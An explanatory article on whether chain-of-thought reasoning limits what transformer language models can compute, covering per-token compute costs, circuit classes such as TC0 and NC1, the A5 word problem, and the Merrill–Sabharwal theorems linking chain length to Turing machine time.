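# Does chain-of-thought reasoning put a limit on what AI can do?

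## How a language model computes, and four meanings of a limit

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes text one token at a time. A token is about a short word or part of a word, and for each one the model runs a calculation whose length its designers fixed in advance. The model therefore does as much calculation per token when it names the capital of France as when it gives the factors of a 300-digit number. Since late 2024, the leading models have handled hard questions by first writing a chain of thought, a series of tokens that the model reads back before it answers. Harder problems can get longer chains, and so more calculation. Researchers disagree about whether this is enough, or whether there are problems that a model with a fixed number of parameters (the numbers that training sets and that define the model) can never solve by reasoning in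 text, however much it writes.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues published in April 2025, describes AI coding agents speeding up AI research until AI systems surpass people at every task during 2027. Its readers care whether chain-of-thought reasoning limits AI because the scenario depends on models that keep solving longer and harder problems. A firm limit on reasoning in text would slow that progress or push developers towards models that reason in another medium.

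### From text to the next token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (Press, 2025) describes the standard version. The model replaces each token of the text with a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A model in the class of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers and vectors of 12,288 numbers.

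Inside a layer, attention carries information from one position in the text to another. For each token, the layer computes three more vectors, called the query, key and value. It scores the newest token's query against the key of each token so far, turns the scores into weights, and adds up the values using those weights. A feed-forward network then transforms each position's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the newest token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one of those tokens. A single run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it yields one new token. The software appends that token to the text and starts the next pass.

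The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text gets longer, so software stores them in a key-value cache. Each new pass computes only the newest token's vectors and reads the rest from the cache. The cache takes up a lot of memory. By Press's formula, a GPT-3-class model stores two vectors per layer for each token, or about 2.4 million numbers per token. Partly for this reason, every model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can attend to at once. In the largest models of 2026 the window is often about a million tokens, and developers had to save memory to reach that length. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a Chinese model that compresses its stored keys and values, and reports that its cache at a million tokens is one tenth the size of its predecessor's.

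In a standard transformer, the cache lets each pass read the internal results of all the passes before it, but it doesn't allow a longer sequence of steps. Layer 40 reads keys and values computed from the outputs of layer 39 at earlier positions, never from a higher layer such as layer 60. Any calculation that stays inside the vectors is therefore at most 96 layers long in a 96-layer model. The model can return a result from the top layer to the bottom one only by writing it down as a token. A chain of 50,000 tokens, each of which depends on the one before, runs through 4.8 million layers in sequence. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) defines chain of thought this way, as output that goes back into the input while the number of layers stays constant.

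### The work behind one token

Most of the arithmetic in a forward pass is multiplying a number by a parameter and adding the product to a running total. That makes two operations per parameter per token. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) uses this figure for the simplest case, in which the text is short and the model uses every parameter in every pass.

Many large models use only a minority of their parameters in any given pass. A mixture-of-experts model splits its feed-forward networks into many sub-networks, called experts, and routes each token to a few of them. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) explains that this separates a model's size from the compute needed to run it. The rule of thumb then applies only to the active parameters. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is an extreme case. Kimi (2026) announced it with 2.8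 trillion parameters and 896 experts, of which 16 are active at a time, and Kimi's model card lists 104 billion active parameters.

So one token from Kimi K3 takes about 2 × 104 billion = 208 billion operations. If the model answers with a single token, writing the answer takes only that many operations, on top of those for reading the question. If it first writes a chain of thought of 50,000 tokens, the total is about ten quadrillion (10¹⁶) operations. At the launch price of $15 per million output tokens, the chain costs 75 cents.

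The rule leaves out attention, and attention is where "the same work for every token" stops being quite true. Each new token has to go through the keys and values of everything before it, so its cost rises with the length of the text. *LEAP-LLM* (2026), a paper on models that interpret heart recordings, gives a formula for the whole chain. For a model with p parameters in its layers, L layers and vectors of length d, which reads a problem of T tokens and then writes n tokens, *LEAP-LLM* (2026) counts

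2pn + 4Ld(nT + n(n − 1)/2)

operations, plus a small term for choosing each token from the vocabulary. The first part is the rule of thumb. The second is attention, and it contains n², so doubling the chain roughly quadruples it once the chain is much longer than the problem.

A GPT-3-class model with 175 billion parameters would need about 355 billion operations for the first token of a chain and about 590 billion for the last, if its window were long enough to hold a problem of 1,000 tokens and a chain of 50,000. Attention accounts for roughly a quarter of the operations over the whole chain. In much longer texts it accounts for most of them, as *Self-Pruned Key-Value Attention* (2026) points out, so developers look for substitutes that need less computation. The larger version of DeepSeek-V4 needs 27% as many operations per token as its predecessor at a million tokens of context.

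None of this changes the number of layers or parameters used in each pass. When people say that a model does a fixed amount of work per token, they mean that these two numbers are fixed. The theorems about single passes depend mainly on the fixed number of layers.

### Work that grows with the input

Theorems about what a model can compute almost always cover a family of questions of every possible length, rather than a single question. They describe how the work grows with the input size, n, which is the length of the problem. Adding two n-digit numbers by hand takes about n steps. Multiplying them by the schoolbook method takes about n². Going through every possible selection from a list of n items takes 2ⁿ, since each item is either in or out. For n = 20, these come to 20, 400 and about a million. For n = 40, they come to 40, 1,600 and about a trillion. Growth like n or n² is called polynomial,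 and growth like 2ⁿ is called exponential. Computer scientists usually use this distinction as a rough guide to what is feasible.

Kolaitis and Sengupta measure chains of thought on the same scale, as a number of tokens that depends on the problem's length, n. For a problem of 1,000 tokens, a chain that grows with the logarithm of n has about 10 tokens, one that grows in proportion to n has about 1,000, and one that grows as n² has about a million. A theorem that holds for one of these growth rates can be false for another, so the claim that "a model with chain of thought can do this" means little unless it specifies how long the chain may be.

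Most of these results are also worst-case claims, which count a model as solving a problem only if it gets every input right. A proof that it can't do so shows that it fails on some inputs, but not whether those inputs are common or extremely rare. An average-case claim is about typical inputs, which can be much easier than the worst ones. For example, two thirds of all whole numbers are divisible by 2 or 3, so finding a factor of a randomly chosen number is usually easy. Cryptographers who want a number that is hard to factor multiply two large primes. Using a language model for office work is closer to the average case, though nobody has a good description of what the average is. Kolaitis and Sengupta list the step from worst-case results to the behaviour of trained models as a central challenge for the field.

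A theorem about growing inputs is even less informative about a single problem. A specific bug in a program has a fixed length, and so does a specific conjecture in mathematics. For any fixed length, the number of possible inputs is finite, so a table of answers would solve them all, and a large enough model could in principle hold that table in its parameters. An impossibility theorem applies only when the model stays the same while the inputs grow without end. It shows that the model eventually fails, but often gives no useful estimate of the length at which failure begins. That could be a hundred tokens, where users would notice, or a length that no one will ever type.

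The mathematics also idealises the model. In Kolaitis and Sengupta's account, the transformer accepts inputs of any length, and the precision of its numbers usually grows with the logarithm of the input length n. Real transformers have limited context windows and fixed precision. This matters most for positive results, because a proof that a transformer can solve a problem at every input length may rely on memory or precision that a real one lacks.

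### Four claims that go by the name of a limit

If a model fails to multiply two 1,000-digit numbers, people who say it has "hit a limit" could mean any of four things. People often switch between these meanings when they argue about chain of thought.

They could mean that no setting of the parameters would let a model of that design do it. This is a claim about expressivity, which is what the design can compute under some setting of its parameters, whether or not training finds that setting. Such a claim always comes with conditions. One that holds for a single forward pass, which a constant-depth circuit can reproduce, may fail once the model can write a few thousand tokens. It's also a very strong claim, because a single working setting refutes it, even if a mathematician built that setting by hand and no training run would ever reach it.

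They could also mean that the model would reach the answer but need too many tokens. Schoolbook multiplication of two 1,000-digit numbers involves a million single-digit products, and writing them out at a few tokens each would overflow a million-token context window. Even without that limit, the price could be too high. At Kimi K3's launch price, a search that writes one token for every possible selection from 20 items costs about $16. With 40 items it costs $16 million, and with 60 items $17 trillion. The 60-item search is impossible in practice, but unlike a mathematical proof of impossibility, this could change as prices change. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* describes how better software and hardware reduce the cost of a token while newer models reason in fewer tokens. How much that helps depends on how fast the work grows with the number of items, n. Each time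 the price halves, the same money buys a search through one more item if the work grows as 2ⁿ, and through about 40% more items if it grows as n².

The third possibility is that good parameters exist but training doesn't find them. Training changes the parameters in small steps towards better predictions or better-rewarded answers, and it can settle on a shortcut that works for the training examples. A model trained on five-digit numbers might learn a method that fails at fifty digits. More tokens wouldn't help such a model, but different training data or a different training method might, without any change to the architecture.

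Last, the model may have the right method but make slips, so its reliability is a matter of degree. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports results for that model on a test of retrieving eight targets hidden in a long text. Accuracy stays above 0.82 up to 256,000 tokens and falls to 0.59 at a million, even though the whole text fits in the context window in both cases. Trying several times and checking the results can help with failures of this kind, but would be useless against an expressivity limit.

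A failed test is compatible with all four claims, so narrowing them down takes further experiments. If the model succeeds when it may write ten times as much, it probably failed because it needed more steps than it was allowed. If the same architecture succeeds after developers retrain it on other data, the problem was in learning. If the model succeeds on some attempts and fails on others, the problem is probably reliability. Only a proof can establish an expressivity limit, because experiments would have to try every possible setting of the parameters.

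## What a model cannot compute in a single pass

There is a proven limit on what a transformer can compute in a single forward pass, and nobody in the debate about chain of thought disputes it. In one pass, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute no more than a shallow circuit of moderate size, the kind computer scientists place in the class TC0. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved this in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), and Kolaitis and Sengupta survey the result and later refinements. It is harder to say exactly which problems the theorem rules out, because nobody has fully worked out what shallow circuits can't do.

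### Shallow circuits

A circuit here is a diagram of gates, each of which takes some bits as input and outputs one bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a majority gate if more than half are. A NOT gate flips its input. The size of a circuit is its number of gates. Its depth is the longest path from an input to the output, which is also the time the circuit takes if all gates on the same level work at once. Each circuit takes inputs of one length, so solving a problem requires a family of circuits, one for every input length n.

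TC0 contains the problems that such families can solve when the depth is the same for every n, the size grows as a polynomial in n, and each gate can take any number of inputs. One example is parity, the question of whether a string has an odd number of ones. For the string 10110, one level of gates checks in parallel whether there is at least one 1, at least two, and so on up to five. (A majority gate can make each of these checks if some of its inputs are fixed.) The first three checks pass and the last two fail, so the string has exactly three ones, and a few more gates confirm that three is odd. A string of a million bits would need a million parallel checks but no extra levels.

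Circuits that can count like this can solve many problems. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) lists multiplication, division and sorting among the problems in TC0. Without majority gates, the class shrinks to AC0. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that AC0 contains neither parity nor majority.

NC1 is the next class up. Each gate takes at most two bits as input, but the circuit's depth may grow with the logarithm of n. Such a circuit finds the parity of eight bits by combining them in pairs, then combining the four results in pairs, then combining the last two. This takes three rounds for eight bits and 20 for a million. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1, and most researchers believe NC1 is larger.

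### Copying a forward pass with gates

Kolaitis and Sengupta describe how to replace a transformer with a circuit piece by piece. They first write every number in the model as bits. The theorem allows a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of n, so for a million tokens each number gets some multiple of 20 bits, enough to record a position in the text. Looking up a token's vector, scoring a query against a key and running the feed-forward network are then arithmetic on short numbers, which small circuits of constant depth can do. Attention scores about n² pairs of tokens, but no score depends on another, so the circuits that compute them can run in parallel, adding width but not depth.

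Averaging is the difficult part to convert into a circuit, because attention over n tokens sums as many as n value vectors. Adding n numbers in constant depth takes majority gates, so the result is a TC0 circuit rather than an AC0 one. Each transformer layer becomes a block of gates of fixed depth, and the blocks are stacked. If each block were 20 levels deep, a 96-layer model would become a circuit of 1,920 levels, whether the text had a hundred tokens or a million.

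A TC0 circuit can reproduce a single pass of a transformer, but a transformer can reproduce every TC0 circuit only if its vectors may get longer as the input grows. A real model's vectors have a fixed length, so one pass can do less than TC0 allows. A few extra passes don't take the model beyond TC0, as He and colleagues show in a lemma. Ten passes, for example, give a circuit about ten times as deep, and that depth is still constant. A chain of thought can exceed the theorem's limit only because its length can grow with the problem.

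### Multiplying permutations by hand

The standard candidate for a problem beyond TC0 is to find the final order of five balls after a list of n instructions, each either p or q. The balls start in a row in the order A B C D E. Instruction p moves the ball in place 1 to place 2, the ball in place 2 to place 3, and the ball in place 3 to place 1. Instruction q does the same with places 3, 4 and 5.

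| Instructions | Start | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p, q, p, q | ABCDE | CABDE | CAEBD | ECABD | ECDAB |
| q, p, p, q | ABCDE | ABECD | EABCD | BEACD | BEDAC |

Both lists use p twice and q twice, but the balls end up in different places, so counting the instructions isn't enough. Counting would be enough if every instruction shifted the whole row by some number of places, with balls that fall off the end returning to the front. Then the order of the instructions wouldn't matter, and a TC0 circuit could add up the shifts and take the remainder after division by five. With only four balls, a TC0 circuit can track even arbitrary shuffles by counting in several stages.

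They don't with five objects, as far as anyone knows. Repeating p and q in different orders can produce 60 of the 120 possible arrangements. Mathematicians call this set of 60 rearrangements A5, and the A5 word problem is to work out the combined effect of a list of them. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) points out that a long program that keeps swapping values between variables poses much the same task.

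The obvious method is to keep a record of the row and apply the instructions one at a time. A faster method is to combine instructions first, since p followed by q is itself a single rearrangement, in which places 1 to 5 receive the balls from places 3, 1, 5, 2 and 4. If many people worked out all the neighbouring pairs at the same time, then the pairs of pairs, they would get through 128 instructions in seven rounds. So the problem is in NC1. But the number of rounds still grows with the list, and nobody has found a method of reasonable size in which it doesn't. David Barrington proved in 1989 that every problem in NC1 can be turned into an A5 word problem with very little work, so if TC0 circuits could solve this one, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class. Researchers call such a problem serial because its steps have to follow one another and working in parallel doesn't shorten it enough.

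The number of rounds grows only logarithmically with the length of the list, so a list of a million instructions takes 20 rounds. If a transformer could do each round in four layers, it would need 80 layers for that list, and a 96-layer model could handle any list that fits in a million-token context window. So even if the two classes differ, such a model might fail only on lists longer than anybody will use.

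The limit also applies to transformers rather than to all language models. Gated DeltaNet, a newer design, updates a stored state at each token, so the number of sequential steps it performs grows with the length of the text. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* cites a proof that one version of Gated DeltaNet can solve the word problem for A5, and for every other finite set of rearrangements, in a single pass.

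### Which limits are proved

Whether TC0 and NC1 differ was apparently still an open question at the start of December 2026, although AI systems had answered several famous questions in complexity theory that year. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science from OpenAI's October release, none of which separates the two classes. In November, Anthropic published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explained in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the proof doesn't give a technique for separating the traditional classes, because algebraic circuits could be much weaker than ordinary ones.

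Other new results also fall well short of separating TC0 from NC1. *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (2026) proves that a certain problem on N-bit inputs needs more than N gates, by a factor of a small power of log N. This is impressive because it holds for ordinary circuits of any depth, but the separation requires showing that some problem in NC1 needs more than polynomially many gates in constant-depth circuits with majority gates. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) improves the bounds for AC0, whose circuits have no majority gates.

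Experts disagree about how soon such questions will be settled. After a week of such announcements, Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he now feels "in [his] bones" that a proof of P ≠ NP is not far. Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that he doesn't expect to live to see one. Even that proof wouldn't settle whether TC0 equals NC1, since both lie inside P.

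Some limits on a single pass don't depend on any conjecture. If the model's numbers keep a fixed number of bits however long the input gets, a forward pass can be computed by AC0 circuits, which provably cannot compute parity. He and colleagues show that such circuits do barely better than a coin toss on long random strings. Real models have fixed precision, but a 32-bit number can count to four billion, so this limit, too, may apply only to inputs far longer than any text a model reads. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) report that the small transformers they trained on parity couldn't even fit their training examples. They attribute the failure to training, not expressivity.

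Another set of unconditional results comes from measuring how much information can pass between tokens. Binghui Peng, Srini Narayanan and Christos Papadimitriou used this approach in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) to study function composition. Suppose a text lists everyone's mother, then everyone's employer, and asks who employs Ann's mother. In a one-layer transformer, the last token has to gather what it needs from the text in one go, before it knows who Ann's mother is. If the layer has H attention heads, each passing on d numbers of p bits, the theorem shows that it must get some questions wrong whenever

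H(d + 1)p < n log n,

where n is the number of people. The right-hand side is roughly the number of bits needed to write down the list of mothers. A layer of a GPT-3-class model has 96 heads of 128 numbers. At 16 bits each, that comes to about 200,000 bits, so the theorem applies only to lists of more than about 14,000 people.

A second layer can look up the employer after the first has found the mother. For deeper models, Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu proved in *Theoretical Limitations of Multi-Layer Transformer* (2024) that, for any fixed L, a model with L layers needs vectors whose length grows as a power of n to compose L functions in sequence. One extra layer makes the same task exponentially easier, so a deeper model can overcome the limit in each of these theorems. But if TC0 ≠ NC1, no fixed number of layers is enough for the A5 word problem. The Chen, Peng and Wu result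 also covers only models in which tokens cannot attend to later ones, as in chatbots. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that a similar theorem for models that read in both directions would be a breakthrough in circuit theory.

### Taking the chain away

He and colleagues used the TC0 bound to predict what a trained model loses without its chain of thought. They define a task's ceiling as the best average accuracy over inputs that a shallow circuit of given depth and size can reach. Assuming a slightly stronger form of the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ, the ceiling for long lists in the A5 word problem is 1 in 60, the same as guessing.

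Average-case statements like this one are usually hard to prove, but this one is possible because anyone can disguise a particular list as a random one. They insert a random rearrangement followed by its inverse between each pair of neighbouring instructions, then merge each insertion into the instruction next to it. The insertions cancel out, so the answer to the disguised list reveals the answer to the original. A circuit that does even slightly better than guessing on random lists could therefore solve the hardest lists, if one ran it on enough disguised copies and compared the results.

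He and colleagues prove three theorems, which hold for any transformer, however developers trained it:

- **Necessity.** If someone replaces the chain with text that doesn't depend on its content, such as filler tokens or a repeat of the question, accuracy can't exceed the ceiling. Filler gives the model more positions to work on in parallel but no more depth.
- **Depth.** No shallow procedure can write the chain in the model's place. The theorem measures how far the imitator's chains are from the model's own, on a scale from 0 for identical to 1 for nothing in common, and this distance is at least the model's accuracy minus the ceiling. For a model that always solves the A5 word problem, it is at least 59/60.
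- **Locality.** The model produces its answer in one pass after the chain ends, so a shallow circuit could read the answer from the question and the finished chain. All the serial work has to happen in the chain.

They then trained small transformers on A5 lists of up to 128 instructions. Models that wrote down the running result after every instruction answered correctly at every length. When the chain was replaced, their accuracy fell to between 0.0148 and 0.0188, about the same as the 0.0167 expected from guessing. Models trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer scored 0.709 to 0.804 with their chains at 32 instructions, and also dropped to chance without them.

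He and colleagues trained other models to answer without a chain of thought, and gave them the correct running result at every position during training. Models with two layers could follow about 8 instructions, those with four layers about 30, and those with eight layers about 110. The longest list in the experiment was not much longer than 110, so the eight-layer models might have managed more. This is good evidence that the number of layers determines how many instructions a model can follow in a single pass on this task.

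The circuit bound doesn't explain every failure in the experiments. Models trained to write only every second running result, or fewer, stayed at chance. A model that can follow 30 rearrangements in one pass should easily multiply two per token, so the models probably didn't learn the method in training. The bound also doesn't fully explain the results when the researchers described A5 lists in words to Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Without a chain, no Qwen3 model scored above 0.030, but the models did just as badly on two sets of rearrangements whose word problems a shallow circuit can solve. Even with its full chain, the 32-billion-parameter model got only 62% of four-instruction lists and 29% of eight-instruction lists right.

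The result closest to ordinary use comes from competition mathematics. He et al. tested four open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on the 500 problems in MATH-500, and also tested the largest on AIME, an American exam for strong school students. They replaced each finished chain of thought with filler and made the model answer immediately. Accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, and by 69 and 82 points on two years of AIME.

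Reordering the sentences in the chain lowered the score by at most 0.045, while shuffling the individual tokens lowered it as much as erasing the chain. This fits the locality theorem, since the model can find a sentence that states the answer wherever it appears in the chain. When Qwen3-32B could see only the first half of its chain on the 2024 AIME, it solved 33% of the problems, and the answer already appeared in that half for 38% of the problems.

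These losses show how heavily the models rely on their chains, but not that the problems are serial, because nobody knows the highest score a model could reach on MATH-500 or AIME without a chain. These models had learned to answer after reasoning, so when abruptly asked for the answer they may do worse than a model trained to answer directly. In their MATH-500 results, He and colleagues take the remaining accuracy, 0.13 to 0.33, as the share of problems that need no serial work. It is safer to read it as what these particular models can do without reasoning first.

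### How far current models get without a chain

*Faith and Fate* (2023), by Nouha Dziri, Ximing Lu, Melanie Sclar and colleagues, was an early and much-cited test of language models on multi-step problems. They gave GPT-4 and other models multi-digit multiplication, logic puzzles and an optimisation task, and found that accuracy collapsed as the problems got bigger. They argued that the models were matching fragments of calculations from their training data. The study is now mainly of historical interest, because it tested models that hadn't been trained to reason at length. Its best-known example, multiplication, is also in TC0, so the circuit bound can't explain why the models failed at it.

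More recent studies measure what leading models can do in a single pass by how long the same tasks take people. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other areas. They used prompts and fixed answer formats to stop the models from reasoning in text first. They then estimated each model's time horizon, which is the time a person needs for tasks that the model gets right half the time.

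GPT-5.5's horizon was about three minutes. The horizon has doubled every 373 days since 2019 (95% confidence interval: 167 to 691 days), roughly half the rate estimated earlier for software tasks with reasoning allowed. If the trend continues, it will reach about seven minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. Ward and colleagues also measured each question's difficulty by the fewest tokens that o3-mini, an older OpenAI reasoning model, needed to solve it. By this measure, GPT-5.5 can solve questions without written reasoning that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens of reasoning.

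The figures are rough, partly because Ward and colleagues used estimates from another AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, where they had no human times. Some questions also test recall, which takes hardly any computation. Others require long answers or several turns, so the model gets many passes and can build on its own output even without a separate chain of thought.

The horizon can rise from model to model without violating the TC0 bound, which limits a single model as its inputs grow. Ward and colleagues don't isolate what causes the rise. They suggest that their figures are a lower bound, since forcing short answers is unnatural for models trained to reason, and better prompting might improve the results. Experiments by He and colleagues suggest depth and size as possible factors. Extra layers let small transformers follow longer A5 lists in one pass, and the largest model they tested on MATH-500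 solved the most problems without its chain. The part of the score that depended on the chain stayed about the same at every size.

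## The view that a long enough chain of thought removes the limit

People who think chain of thought removes the single-pass limit compare a transformer to a computer's processor. A processor does a small, fixed amount of work in each clock cycle, yet it can run programs of any length because it stores the result of one cycle and uses it in the next. Similarly, a chain of T tokens gives the model T passes in sequence, and the TC0 theorem doesn't apply if T grows with the problem.

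Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, made this argument precise by comparing transformers with Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a long tape of cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that is on one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of states. At each step it reads the symbol under the head, and a fixed table of rules determines which symbol it writes there, which state it enters and which way the head moves. A Turing machine can compute anything that an ordinary program can, with only polynomially more steps.

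### What a chain of a given length can do

Merrill and Sabharwal write CoT(t) for the set of problems that some transformer can solve with a chain of t tokens, where t can depend on the input size n. TIME(t) is the set of problems that a Turing machine can solve in about t steps, and SPACE(s) is the set that it can solve with about s cells of tape. They prove that

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ SPACE(t + log n)

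and that CoT(t) also lies inside TIME(t² + n²), if one ignores factors that grow only as a power of a logarithm. The symbol ⊆ means that every problem in the set on its left is also in the set on its right.

The left-hand inclusion supports the optimists' view. If a Turing machine solves a problem in 5,000 steps, some transformer solves it with a chain of 5,000 tokens, plus the tokens of the answer.

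The memory bound, SPACE(t + log n), holds because a Turing machine can simulate the transformer using little memory. It keeps the chain on its tape, which takes about t cells, and computes each new token from scratch, erasing its working afterwards. The working takes very little space because a single pass is only a TC0 computation. Merrill and Sabharwal get the time bound by counting operations. The transformer runs n + t passes, and each pass goes through at most n + t keys and values, so there are at most (n + t)² operations on short numbers, which is never more than 2(n² + t²). When the chain is at least as long as the problem, a transformer with t tokens can therefore do at least as much as a Turing machine can in t steps, and at most as much as one can in about t² steps.

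How much a chain of thought helps depends on how fast it grows with the input length n. A chain that grows with the logarithm of n adds little. The memory bound then allows only problems that a Turing machine can solve with a logarithmic amount of tape, a class called L that is close to TC0. Most researchers believe that L doesn't include the problem of deciding whether one place can be reached from another through a network of one-way streets. Merrill and Sabharwal could not name any specific problem for which a logarithmic chain helps.

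A transformer can simulate any finite automaton with a chain of thought as long as the problem. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory, which reads its input once and updates its state at each symbol. The A5 word problem fits this description because the current order of the five balls is the state. A transformer can write down the new order after each instruction, as the small models trained by He and colleagues did, and finish a list of n instructions in n + 1 tokens. So if TC0 and NC1 differ, a linear chain lets a transformer solve problems it can't solve in a single pass. A chain that grows as n² is enough for the one-way streets problem.

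Transformers with chains of polynomial length solve exactly the problems in P. This follows from the two time bounds. If the chain has nᶜ tokens for some constant c, the transformer can do whatever a Turing machine does in nᶜ steps, and a Turing machine can simulate the transformer in roughly n²ᶜ steps, which is still polynomial. Merrill and Sabharwal present this result as the first exact match between a type of transformer and a standard complexity class.

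The match with polynomial time also sets an upper limit. If P ≠ NP, no chain of polynomial length can always find the shortest tour of a set of cities. The same is true of any polynomial-time program on an ordinary computer, so this is no reason to expect less of language models than of other software. The theorem is a much weaker guide to how much computation a problem takes, since n¹⁰ is also a polynomial. Merrill and Sabharwal expect that running a polynomial number of passes through a large model will usually be intractable.

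### Recording a Turing machine in tokens

To prove the left-hand inclusion, Merrill and Sabharwal had to deal with the fact that a Turing machine overwrites its tape, whereas a transformer can only add tokens to the end of a text. They have the transformer write down the changes to the tape instead of the tape itself. Each token in the chain records one step of the Turing machine: the state it entered, the symbol it wrote and the move of its head. Anyone with the full list of changes can work out what is in any cell.

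A machine can add one to a binary number as follows. It starts on the leftmost digit in the "seek" state and moves right until it reaches a blank cell. It then enters the "carry" state and moves left, changing each 1 to a 0, until it reaches a 0, which it changes to a 1. Given 011 (three), it produces 100 (four).

| Token | Head on cell | Symbol there | Where the model finds the symbol | What it writes |
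|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | input | seek, 0, right |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | input | seek, 1, right |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | input | seek, 1, right |
| 4 | 4 | blank | nowhere, so the cell is blank | carry, blank, left |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | token 3 | carry, 0, left |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | token 2 | carry, 0, left |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | token 1 | halt, 1, stay |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | token 7 | 1 |
| 9 | 2 | 0 | token 6 | 0 |
| 10 | 3 | 0 | token 5 | 0 |

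The last three tokens are the answer. (Merrill and Sabharwal use separate tapes for the input, the working and the output, which the table merges into one.)

Before it can write a token, the model has to compute the head's position. That position is the sum of all the moves so far, but attention computes averages. Before token 6, the head has moved right three times and left twice, so it is one cell to the right of its starting point. Attention returns 1/5, which is the total divided by the number of moves.

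Next, the model has to find the last token that wrote in that cell. Token 9, for example, has to read cell 2. Tokens 2 and 6 both wrote there, and the symbol from token 6 is the current one. The head is one cell to the right of the start for all three tokens, but the averages are 1 for token 2, 1/5 for token 6 and 1/8 for token 9, so a search for a token with the same average would find nothing.

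Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with what they call the layer-norm hash. Layer normalisation is a standard part of transformers that shifts the entries of a vector so that they average zero, and then scales the vector to a fixed length. Suppose that the head is x cells from its starting point after i moves. The model has x/i from averaging the moves. It also gets 1/i by averaging over i tokens of which one carries a 1 and the others a 0. From these it forms the vector (x/i, 1/i, −x/i, −1/i), whose entries already average zero. Normalisation then only rescales it, and i cancels out:

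φ(x) = (x, 1, −x, −1) / √(2x² + 2).

The hash for x = 1 is (½, ½, −½, −½), whether the average was 1, 1/5 or 1/8. Attention scores a query against a key by multiplying their entries in pairs and adding the products. Two of these hashes score exactly 1 if their positions are equal and less otherwise. For x = 1 and x = 2, the score is about 0.95. The hash from token 9 therefore scores highest against those from tokens 2 and 6.

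To choose between them, the construction adds a bonus to the scores of later tokens, too small to outweigh any difference in position. Token 6 therefore scores highest, and the model reads a 0. Attention also returns the hash of the token it found, so the model can check whether the position matches. If it doesn't, the machine has never written in that cell, so the model uses the input symbol, or a blank if there is none.

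The last step is to apply the rule. The newest token contains the machine's state, the search has found the symbol, and a feed-forward network can store a finite table of rules. All of this takes a fixed number of layers, however long the chain becomes.

A transformer built this way runs just one machine, whose rules are in its parameters. But a universal Turing machine can run any program written on its tape. *Ask, and it shall be given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to construct a single transformer of constant size that can compute any computable function, given the right prompt. A universal machine is only slightly slower than the machines it imitates, needing about t log t steps to run a program that takes t steps.

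### Attention and precision

In 2019, before today's reasoning models, Jorge Pérez, Javier Marinković and Pablo Barceló proved that transformers are Turing-complete. This means they can compute anything computable, because for every Turing machine there is a transformer that computes the same function. *Encoder–Decoder Transformers* (Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues, 2026) lists the assumptions behind this proof. The model calculates with exact fractions, however many digits they need. It receives extra numbers that mark each token's position, and it uses hard attention, which puts all its weight on the highest-scoring tokens. Real models use softmax attention, which gives every token some weight.

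These assumptions make a large difference. Ahvonen and colleagues studied the same type of transformer with softmax attention, a fixed number of bits and no information about position. If such a model writes without end, it eventually repeats a loop in which no token occurs twice, so it can't keep a growing record of anything.

Merrill and Sabharwal relied on weaker assumptions than Pérez and colleagues. Their construction works without position markers, and the bits of precision it needs grow only with the logarithm of the text's length. They kept hard attention and made two smaller changes to the standard design, so that a token can't attend to itself and layer normalisation can act on a chosen part of a vector.

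The logarithmic precision that the layer-norm hash needs soon exceeds what standard number formats provide. The hashes for head positions 99 and 100 cells from the start get a score about 5 billionths below 1. Numbers in the common 32-bit format are about 60 billionths apart just below 1, so a computer using that format would round the score to 1 and confuse the two cells. Many models are even less precise, calculating with 16 bits or fewer. This construction would fail on texts far shorter than those that language models handle every day, although a more robust one might work.

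Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved a similar theorem for constant-bit precision, using circuits in place of Turing machines. A chain of T tokens lets a transformer of fixed depth evaluate any circuit with T gates, provided that the length of its vectors grows with the logarithm of the input size. A chain of only logarithmic length doesn't let such a transformer solve problems outside AC0, the class that also limits a single pass at constant precision.

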